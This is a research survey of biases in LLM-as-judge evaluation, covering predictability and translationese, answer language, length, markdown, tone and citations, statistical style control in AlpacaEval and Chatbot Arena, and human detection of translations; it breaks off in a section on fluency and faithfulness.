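Kunz and colleagues tested whether translationese is more predictable. An annotator picked 600 subtitle lines that OPUS-MT had translated into unidiomatic Swedish and wrote an idiomatic version of each. For example, a literal translation of "Let's go" is "Låt oss gå", while the idiomatic version is "Nu går vi" ("now we're going"). GPT-5 also translated the same lines.

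The experimenters then ran each of the competing translations through sixteen versions of small and medium-sized models, either by itself or after a request to translate the English line, and recorded which translation had the lower perplexity. The table shows how often it was the human translation for seven of the models.

| Model | Human version against OPUS-MT, Swedish only | With the English line | With the English line and ten earlier lines | Human version against GPT-5, Swedish only | With the English line |
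|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 42.2% | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 8B | 56.7% | 43.0% | 50.7% | 44.5% | 34.2% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 48.3% | 33.7% | 38.2% | 41.2% | 30.2% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 49.7% | 41.3% | 45.5% | 43.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 47.3% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 45.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.3% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 58.3% | 48.7% | 55.7% | 46.3% | 29.7% |

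Kunz and colleagues describe the models as biased towards translationese throughout, which seems too strong for the first column. With 600 pairs, a model with no preference could easily score four points above or below 50%. Twelve of the sixteen models were within that range, and the human version was more predictable to the other four. This looks more like no preference than a preference for translationese, though it is still a poor result, since the annotator had chosen lines where the OPUS-MT version sounded wrong.

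With the English line in the prompt, the human version was more predictable in less than half of the pairs for all sixteen models. The change from the prompt without it was largest in lines that the annotator had marked as direct translations, as expected if the models were following the English word by word. For three of the best models, the OPUS-MT version of these lines was more predictable in 37% to 45% of cases without the English and in 54% to 71% with it, even though the prompt with the English also included ten earlier lines of dialogue.

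The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to interpret because its translations were often good. The second annotator judged them as acceptable as the human version in about 40% of cases and better in another 6%. They may be more predictable to a model simply because they are ordinary Swedish.

These figures don't measure preference, because nobody asked the models which translation was better. A model could easily find "Låt oss gå" more probable and still choose "Nu går vi" when asked to judge. If judges do follow probability, their preference for translationese should be strongest when they can see the source while scoring the translation, as in the idiom experiments.

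### Choosing between answers in different languages

A judge that prefers predictable text should also prefer some languages to others, because models are trained on far more English than Yoruba. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages. Each of seven judges had to pick the better of two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. In some tests, one answer was in English and the other in another language. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the language.

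The researchers measured a judge's preference for English by switching which answer was in English:

English preference = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language

If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, its preference for English is 10 percentage points. When the question was in English, the judges mostly preferred English answers. When it was in the other language, their preferences differed. Aya Expanse 32B still almost always preferred English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained specifically for multilingual judging, almost always preferred the language of the question.

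Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether perplexity explained this. A terse exam answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased its reply differently. So they let each judge answer the question in its own way, had GPT-4.1 insert the exam's answer into that reply, and measured perplexity only on the inserted words.

The correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4 for M-Prometheus-14B. The negative sign means the judge tended to favour the more predictable answer, as expected, but perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

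Some of that correlation may reflect knowledge. A model that has learned the capital of Australia will find "Canberra" a more predictable answer than "Sydney", and will also choose it because it is correct. The same could be true of the chat answers that Wataoka and colleagues studied, although small models such as Vicuna-7B were probably not often better informed than the voters.

The researchers then compared two equations for the strength of a judge's preference, one with perplexity alone and one with a separate term for each language:

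preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + (term for the language pair)

The language terms improved the fit, most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both answers were in English.

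This rules out a simple version of the hypothesis in which only perplexity, measured this way, matters. It is weaker evidence that language has an effect of its own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their perplexity figures are noisy, partly because they could not check GPT-4.1's rewording by hand. If the figures capture only part of how unfamiliar Yoruba is to a judge, the rest will show up in the language term.

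#### Equivalent answers in English and Chinese

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each with a better and a worse response. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the whole set into Chinese. Four judges then compared each better English response with its Chinese translation, in both orders, and could declare a tie.

Yin also had the judges compare the better and worse responses, first in English and then in Chinese. The last two columns of the table show how often a verdict changed with the language and, for comparison, how often an English verdict changed when the two responses swapped places.

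| Judge | Tie between equivalent answers | English preferred | Chinese preferred | Verdict changed with the language | English verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |

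The judges nearly always correctly judged the two answers equivalent, and when they didn't, they more often chose the Chinese one. If predictability decided these cases and English is more predictable to these models, they should have chosen the English answer more often. However, Yin did not measure perplexity, so it is only an assumption that English is more predictable to them.

The judges were still most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's from 90.5% to 87.8%, with ties counted as half right. Translating a pair into Chinese changed about as many verdicts as swapping the order of the English responses. Some of these changes may be due to faulty translations, but when Yin left out 19 items that an automatic check had flagged, the share of verdicts that changed still ranged from 9.1% to 13.8% across the Chinese and mixed-language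 versions.

### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

The result that is hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis comes from judges that score one answer at a time. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Professional translators produced the non-English versions.

The prompted judges' average score on a five-point scale was 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The judges were more generous in languages they knew less well, which is the opposite of what the familiarity view suggests. The reward models gave English their lowest average score. Languages that account for less of the web tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.81). Two further judges, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same tendency, with gaps between languages of 0.55 to 1.28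 points.

This can matter a lot when a developer uses one cutoff for every language. On safety questions, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian answers above a shared cutoff.

#### Whether judges are lenient or miss mistakes

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a judge's standard for good writing is less strict in a language it handles poorly. But they analysed only the scores of the worse answer in each pair, so another explanation is possible. A judge that handles Hindi less well than English will miss more of the faults in a bad Hindi answer and score it too high. It might also miss the merits of a good Hindi answer and score it too low.

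Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. The reward models' scores varied more in English (standard deviation 5.92) than in Hindi (4.70), as one would expect if the models distinguish good answers from bad less sharply in Hindi. Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked the better chat answer first 99% of the time in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. If some earlier studies, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite, scored mostly good answers, poor comprehension could also explain why they found lower scores in low-resource languages.

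The prompted judges' accuracy barely changed between languages. But accuracy is a weak check here, because the researchers counted equal scores as correct, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have had perfect accuracy.

Missed faults probably don't fully explain the preference, though. In the Ukrainian safety example, the reward model still ranked the better answer first 87% of the time, compared with 93% in English. If the scores had risen that much for bad answers alone, the model would probably have made many more mistakes, so the good answers' scores probably rose too.

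#### Surprisal per token and in total

Zhou, Resck and colleagues also found that scores rose with the model's uncertainty, which they measured mainly by total surprisal, the sum of the surprisal of all the tokens in an answer. Log perplexity is the average per token. The total can differ greatly between languages even when the average doesn't, because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens. Suppose a model splits a sentence into 10 tokens in English and 26 in Hebrew, with 2 bits of surprisal per token in both languages. The average is the same, but the total is 20 bits in English and 52 in Hebrew.

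The measured values for one reward model look much like this:

| Language | Average total surprisal of an answer | Average surprisal per token |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 |

Hebrew and English are about equally predictable per token, but Hebrew is 2.6 times as surprising in total. Zhou, Resck and colleagues prefer the total because the content is the same in every language, so a higher total should mean that the language is harder for the model.

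However, surprisal per token varies so little that the total is almost a count of tokens. Dividing the total by the per-token value gives roughly 280 tokens for an average Hebrew answer and 110 for an English one. Token count is a reasonable sign of how well a model's designers provided for Hebrew, but it doesn't separately measure how predictable the wording was to the model. The per-token values are also suspiciously high. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,000 would have a surprisal of only about 11.8 per token in natural-log units, which such calculations normally use.

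Other measures also link uncertainty to high scores. One reward model predicts five separate qualities, and its predictions differed more from one another in the languages that got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When two prompted judges graded the same answer five times, their reasoning also varied more in those languages, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. As with perplexity in the exam experiment, uncertainty did not fully explain the preference. Adding the language to an equation that already contained total surprisal improved the fit in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and task type.

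### How the results fit together

Several of the apparent conflicts disappear once we separate two texts in the same language from texts in different languages. The earlier equation for a judge's score then needs one more term:

score = quality + language offset + b × predictability + noise

where the language offset is the same for every answer in a language. If the offset for Hindi is half a point, two Hindi answers worth 3 and 4 will score 3.5 and 4.5, and the better one still wins by a point. The offset cancels in any comparison within a language, so b could be positive there even if judges give higher scores to Hindi than to English. Self-preference and translationese are both questions about b. An average score for each language mostly tells us about the offset.

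Zhou, Resck and colleagues found mixed results within languages. In the two sets of chat questions, three of the four reward models tended to give lower scores to answers with higher total surprisal, as the familiarity view predicts. On safety questions and reasoning problems, all four tended to give such answers higher scores. But within one language, total surprisal rises with the length of an answer, so these results may show only that the models marked down long chat answers and rewarded long solutions to reasoning problems. Surprisal per token is the better measure here, preferably with answers of equal length.

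The offset can't explain why judges preferred English to Yoruba in the exam experiment, since it would favour Yoruba. Poor comprehension might explain both results. A judge scoring a single bad answer in a language it reads badly misses the faults and scores it too high, but if it has to choose between that answer and an English one, it may pick the one it can understand. Yin's judges read both English and Chinese well and could call a tie, so they had little reason to score an answer too high or to choose one because it was easier to understand.

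The studies of answer language are therefore weaker evidence about translationese than they first seem. They show that perplexity is a poor guide to how judges treat whole languages, but predictability could still influence a judge comparing two German answers, and the evidence from Wataoka and colleagues suggests it has some effect there.

### An experiment that could establish cause

All of these results are correlations between verdicts and existing properties of the texts. To show that predictability raises scores, an experimenter has to change how predictable a text is to the judge without changing the text.

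Further training can change how predictable each kind of wording is to a judge. The experimenter would make two copies of one judge, then train one to predict German articles by native authors and the other to predict German articles translated from English. The articles would cover similar topics and have no grades attached. Both copies would then compare the same new pairs of German answers, in both orders. The answers in each pair would have the same content and length, but one would have native wording and the other translated wording.

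effect = share of pairs won by the translated wording under the copy trained on translations − its share under the copy trained on native text

If the translated wording wins 46% of pairs when one copy judges and 38% when the other does, the training changed the win rate by 8 percentage points. Both copies judged the same pairs and neither wrote the answers, so the change can't be due to differences in answer quality or to self-recognition.

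The experimenter would have to confirm that the training changed the perplexity of the new answers, and that both copies were still equally good at spotting factual errors. If the familiarity view is right, the verdicts should also change most in the pairs where relative perplexity changed most. If perplexity changed a lot and the verdicts did not, that would be strong evidence against the view. Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding suggests this, since their small models' verdicts barely shifted towards predictable stories during training, but ordinary training changes a model's abilities as well as which text it predicts well.

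Even with a positive result, the copy trained on translations might have learned that this is how good German is written, which is closer to the human-taste view. To help distinguish this explanation from predictability, a third copy could learn to predict the same translations, each with a note that an editor had rejected it for bad style. If this copy also came to favour translated wording, predictability would be the likely cause. If it rated that wording lower, even though the wording had become just as predictable to it, the preference would depend on whether the judge has learned to associate a style with approval.

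The same design would work for self-preference. Researchers could train a judge to predict another model's answers as well as it predicts its own. If familiarity explains self-preference, the judge should then stop favouring its own answers over equally good ones from the other model.

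## How far length, formatting and tone move a verdict

Changing an answer's length, layout or tone is much easier than changing how predictable it is to a judge. An experimenter can have a language model pad an answer, add headings or make it sound angry, then check whether the verdict changes. But it is difficult to keep everything else the same, since a rewrite that adds words often adds information too.

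### Length

*Judging the Judges* tested length in two ways, with five judges released in 2024 and 2025. For the first test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and padded versions, averaging 178 words, that were meant to elaborate without adding facts. The second test paired 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, with copies cut off at about 40% of their length. In the table, the preference score is the share of padded pairs in which the judge chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so zero means no preference.

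| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in padded pairs | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The truncation test proves little on its own, because a judge that always picks the longer text would get a perfect score. But GPT-4o and Claude did very well on it without favouring padded answers, so they were probably responding to the content of the longer answers. The other three judges favoured longer answers even when the extra length added little.

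The paper describes Claude as preferring concise answers. With only 50 pairs, though, a judge with no preference could easily score −0.12 by chance. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the padded version, which was meant to be longer, came out shorter.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared judges with people on five surface features, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone the feature down. Four reward models and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared these two versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have been present in both. Three people also voted on each pair.

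The judges chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. Length and vagueness were the two features on which the prompted judges differed most from people. But the two versions did not have quite the same content. In the printed example, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds jogging, cycling, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so a judge could prefer it for the extra detail.

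#### Newer judges

Padding now seems to count against an answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven prompted judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026, on 500 mathematics and science questions. Each question came with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and the experimenters padded one of them. They also sent every original prompt twice, to see how often a judge changed its verdict for no reason:

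excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

If padding changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 3%, the excess is 9 points. Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only when the excess is clearly above 5 points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding, but all five 2026 judges penalized it. When the experimenters padded the clearer answer, these judges switched to the other one often enough to count as biased. An earlier benchmark padded only the worse answer. That design would miss this bias, because a judge that penalizes padding would pick the better answer and look unbiased.

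The switch may not always be a mistake. The better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear. Some readers might also prefer the rival once the better answer is padded, but Lukassen and colleagues did not ask people to compare the padded versions.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no relationship between length and verdicts. They tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of questions answered by various chatbots. The highest correlation between difference in length and verdict for any judge was 0.010. Chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 with that many comparisons, so all 21 correlations are effectively zero.

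However, these were ordinary answers of varying quality, so if the longer ones were better on average, a correlation of zero means the judges gave them too little credit. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used a single prompt. Their result is good evidence that length no longer decides many verdicts on this benchmark, and it fits Lukassen and colleagues' finding that newer judges don't reward padding.

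### Markdown and lists

Markdown is a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. *Judging the Judges* presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders, for 50 questions. Two people then chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs, with the formatting displayed.

The last two columns of the table give the judges' scores for two of the five topics in the full set. A score of +1 means the judge always chose markdown, and −1 means it always chose prose.

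| Judge | Chose markdown (30 pairs) | Chose prose (30 pairs) | Score, mathematics | Score, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| People | 57% | 43% | | |

Four of the five judges chose markdown over prose in 73% to 97% of pairs, while people chose it in 57%. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as people did. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose prose only once.

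The human figure is uncertain. One of the two annotators was the paper's author. One annotator chose markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than if both had chosen at random. The author excluded a third volunteer's results because that person picked the first answer every time. Given the paper's margin of error of about 13 percentage points, the true human rate could be as high as 70%, which is still far below the rates of the two Gemini judges.

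All five judges favored markdown less in creative writing than in mathematics. A reader might reasonably do the same, since numbered steps help more with a calculation than with a story. The paper doesn't break down the human choices by topic, so we can't tell whether people also preferred markdown in the technical answers.

A judge that picks the markdown version almost every time may prefer it only slightly, like the reward model that learns a slight preference for lists. To measure that preference, an experimenter would have to make the markdown version gradually worse in some other way until the judge switched to prose.

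Bharadwaj and colleagues' results for lists look quite different. The judges chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually chose it too. The reward models picked lists about as often as the human majority and disagreed with it in only about 15% of pairs. Majority voting makes people look more decided than they are. If each of three voters independently picks the list 75% of the time, the majority will pick it 84% of the time. But the same effect would raise 57% only to about 60%, so it can't explain the whole difference. The two experiments also used different texts and different people, and people may like a simple list more than an answer full of headings and bold type.

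### Tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. One answer to each question agreed excessively with the user. People chose that answer about half the time, while prompted AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The reward models scored the flattering answer higher about as often as people preferred it, but in different cases, so they disagreed with the human majority in roughly 40% of pairs.

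Emotional language affects new judges at least as much as old ones. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on 150 questions, with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They report average accuracy across this test and the two padding tests. For the five 2026 judges, that average fell from 94–98% on the original answers to 77–84% on the altered ones. Padding the worse answer shouldn't reduce the accuracy of a judge that penalizes padding, so most of the loss must come from the tone test and from padding the better answer. Accuracy on those two tests would then fall by an average of roughly 18 to 26 points.

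Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each option instead of a written verdict. A typical one chose the better answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time when that answer was rewritten to be emotional.

These rewrites probably changed more than tone. In the paper's illustration, an answer that compares two decimal numbers adds that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A reader who wanted to know which number is larger would reasonably prefer the other answer. Which rewrite they saw accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the prompted judges changed their verdicts, so some rewrites swayed nearly every judge and others almost none. Perhaps the rewrites that changed verdicts were bad answers. Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human ratings of them, so the figures don't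 show whether the judges were biased against emotion or reasonably marked down muddled writing.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve kinds of bias, including length, authority and assertive tone. It reports that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are highly susceptible to several of them.

### Citations, jargon and vagueness

Lukassen and colleagues added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of two answers. When the better answer had the citation, the 2026 judges tended to switch to the other one. This contradicts an earlier benchmark, which describes judges as trusting answers that cite a source.

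The typed decision models show the pattern most clearly. A typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time without citations. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised accuracy to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The judge was avoiding the citation in both cases, so the rise doesn't mean it had become better at judging.

Judges may have good reason to avoid an answer with invented references. Some of the invented sources were implausible, and a reader who noticed a fake one would trust the rest of the answer less. The experiment shows that judges react to citations, but testing whether they penalize good sourcing would require real references.

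Bharadwaj and colleagues found large gaps between judges and people on jargon and vagueness. In the jargon test, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". The vagueness test compared an answer that made many general claims with one that made a few specific ones. For each feature, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, so they matched people less often than random choices would have.

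Across all five features, the presence of an exaggerated feature correlated weakly and negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but clearly positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). This fits the human-taste view only if judges amplify the preferences they learn. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon in just 54.4% of the cases where only one answer contained it.

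### Style and factual errors

In most of these tests, neither answer contained a deliberate mistake. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether a stylistic change lowers a judge's rating of an answer more than a factual error does. They took one model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by a model judge, and made one type of change at a time to all of them. GPT-4o-mini then compared the altered answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

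| Change to every answer | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model with a score of 50 would fall to 43.5 if its answers contained wrong facts and to 18.5 if they were compressed. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges weight style more heavily than factual accuracy.

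But sarcasm is obvious, while a judge has to detect an error before it can penalize it. GPT-4o-mini was not good at detecting errors. When Norman and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs labelled by correctness, it agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%. Judges like these would probably have penalized the wrong answers by far more than 13%.

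The high JudgeBench scores are also evidence for the quality view. A judge that mainly rewarded style could reach 96% only if the correct answer had the better style in nearly every pair.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate style, correctness and other qualities separately before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they compared, style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decides the verdict, because the same judge produced both ratings. If the judge had no clear definition of "style" and based that rating on its overall assessment, the correlation would be just as high.

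### Statistical style control

In style control, benchmark organizers estimate how much length and layout affect the verdicts and subtract that effect, because they can't rewrite every answer to make these features the same.

The best-known example for model judges is a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. The baseline model has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition, but this fell to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

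Their correction uses a regression, which finds the combination of factors that best predicts the verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + c × d + q))

where s is how much stronger the model is than the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, c is the effect of length on the verdict, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. They scale d so that very large differences add little more than large ones. After estimating s, c and q, they set d to zero, which gives the win rate the model would be expected to have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

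#### How a ranking changes

Suppose model A wins 52% of comparisons with answers as long as the baseline's, and model B wins 58% with longer answers. B is ahead. To apply the correction, we convert B's win rate into the exponent in the formula, which is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. If B's answers have an average length difference of 1 and the regression gives c as 0.4, length accounts for 0.4 of that exponent. What remains is −0.08, which corresponds to a win rate of 48%. A keeps its 52% and moves ahead. (The full method averages over instructions instead of using one average length, and q is left out here.)

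The real leaderboard had a similar reversal. A fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Mistral's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, GPT-4 rose 20 places, with a win rate of 30.2% to Mistral's 30.0%.

The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the rise could be due to chance. The judge had probably rewarded length more than the voters did.

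Chatbot Arena's human voters also favored longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control for Chatbot Arena itself, where it corrects for people's preferences. LMSYS, which ran the site, added differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to its ranking equation. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520.

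Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. If the features are scaled in the usual way, a typical difference in length would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. Lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when LMSYS controlled only for formatting, but 0.031 when it also controlled for length. Most of the apparent preference for lists therefore arose because lists tended to appear in longer answers. With both controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

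#### The risk of removing real quality

The regression doesn't show why longer answers win. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better. If a model often writes such answers, style control will give it a lower score than it deserves.

Suppose that half of the length effect in the example above comes from useful explanations. The correction should then subtract 0.2 instead of 0.4, leaving 0.12, which keeps model B ahead of A with a win rate of 53%. The ranking depends on how much of the length effect is bias, which the regression does not estimate.

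In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat service compared answers as they appeared on the screen and tended to prefer the ones that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate waiting with careful thought. It controls for loading time, which lowers the ranks of models that reason before answering. But if reasoning improves the answers, the control also removes part of that improvement from the ranking. Controls for tone have the same problem. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) adjust Chatbot Arena's ranking for emojis and positive language, but warn that positive answers may also be better.

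Correcting for length can also inflate a win rate. In AlpacaEval, a developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the best of those that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose whenever its answer was short and win whenever it was not, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% uncorrected and 25.9% after length control. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient c small unless the data clearly require a larger value, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

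Even without manipulation, the method needs both short and long answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has both. If a model always writes at length, its win rate for shorter answers is a guess based on the equation's assumed form. The paper suggests asking models for shorter or longer answers when the data lack them.

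In Dubois and colleagues' test with the baseline model, the correction raised the win rate of its concise answers against its normal ones from 22.9% to 41.9%, still below 50%. Only readers who compared the two sets of answers could tell whether the concise ones had lost something useful or the correction was too small.

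## Whether people prefer the same text

Most of the experiments so far count a judge's preference as an error when human readers don't share it. This isn't a safe standard for translated or machine-written prose, because readers may not notice the feature in question and different groups of readers may give different answers.

### Whether readers recognize a translation

Wein gave 120 English passages to eight graduate students with a background in linguistics, four of them native English speakers. Half of the passages were originally written in English, and half were human translations, ten each from Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Russian and Spanish. The passages came from parliamentary debates, United Nations proceedings, literature, political commentary and TED talks, and each was 90 to 300 tokens long.

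The raters correctly identified 49.7% of the passages, about the same as chance. Native speakers scored 50.6% and the others 48.8%. Eight raters are few, but the result makes a true average above about 55% unlikely. On average, the raters labelled 65% of the originals and 66% of the translations as original. Their agreement with one another was barely above chance, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All eight labelled nine of the passages original, and six of those were translations.

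The eight raters knew what to look for, since their comments mention odd prepositions, unnatural sentence structure and repetition, which are established marks of translation. Classifiers exceed 90% accuracy on the same genres. People in an earlier Finnish study that Wein cites reached 61.5% and 63.1% accuracy in its two rounds, slightly better than these raters.

If raters can't recognize translationese, asking them to penalize it will mostly add noise to their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings will learn little about translationese. A developer could use a classifier to detect it instead, but would need a reason to penalize it other than readers' complaints, such as wanting more variety across millions of answers. This reasoning applies to competent human translation into English, not to clumsily literal wording.

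Wein's raters saw each passage on its own and never said which ones they liked. A study of novels found that people can prefer one version of a text without knowing that the other is a machine translation.

### Translated novels

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 avid readers to compare human and machine translations of 15 recent novels. The originals were in French, Polish and Japanese, and the human English translations were published in 2025 or 2026, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-5.4 translated each novel's opening in pieces, then GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed and revised the drafts.

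Each reader read the openings of two novels, about 8,000 words each, in both versions. The order varied, and nobody told them which version was which. After a day's break they compared the same versions side by side in chunks of about 300 words. With two readers per novel, this gave 30 comparisons of whole excerpts and 772 comparisons of chunks.

Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 excerpts, a margin that could easily be due to chance. They also preferred it in 522 of the 772 chunks (68%), a difference that remained statistically significant after Ferstler and colleagues accounted for repeated judgments by the same readers. Even so, readers were fairly or very willing to continue after 54% of the machine excerpts, compared with 66% of the human ones.

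The machine version's main weakness was uneven quality. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine chunks, compared with 12% of the human chunks. The machine version won between 4% and 88% of a novel's chunks, depending on the novel.

Even after reading both versions, readers identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases. In 28 of 30, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. They may have liked a version more because they believed a person had written it, or they may have assumed the better version was human. Readers compared the chunks after forming these beliefs, so those comparisons are not entirely independent evidence.

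All the automatic scores favored the machine translations. One of them, LiTransProQA, is based on a prompted judge's answers to a set of questions about literary translation. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the readers' choices.

| Measure | Human translation | Machine translation | Correlation with readers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiTransProQA, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge | 0.920 | 0.996 | −0.12 |
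| CometKiwi | 0.722 | 0.760 | −0.32 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 8.66 | 8.35 | −0.08 |

The first result is partly explained by the translation pipeline, which had used a modified version of the LiTransProQA questions to find faults in its own drafts, so the machine text had already passed a similar test. This doesn't explain the other two results, but CometKiwi may have given human translations lower scores for moving away from the source, since it also preferred literal translations of idioms in all nine languages of the earlier idiom experiment.

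In a smaller trial, five native speakers compared translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. They preferred the human version in 103 of 111 chunks, and four of the five correctly identified the machine translation. A Polish reader found "posthumous press articles" in the machine translation where the human translator had used the ordinary word for an obituary. Most of the five were researchers or volunteers, so the exact figures mean little, but the result suggests that readers' difficulty in recognizing machine translations into English may not extend to other languages.

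#### Fluency and faithfulness

A metric that rewards closeness to the source should give lower scores to translations that read like original English. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for this pattern in 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. They measured fluency with a classifier that saw only the order of the parts of speech, such as noun, verb and preposition:

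fluency = 1 − P(paragraph is a translation)

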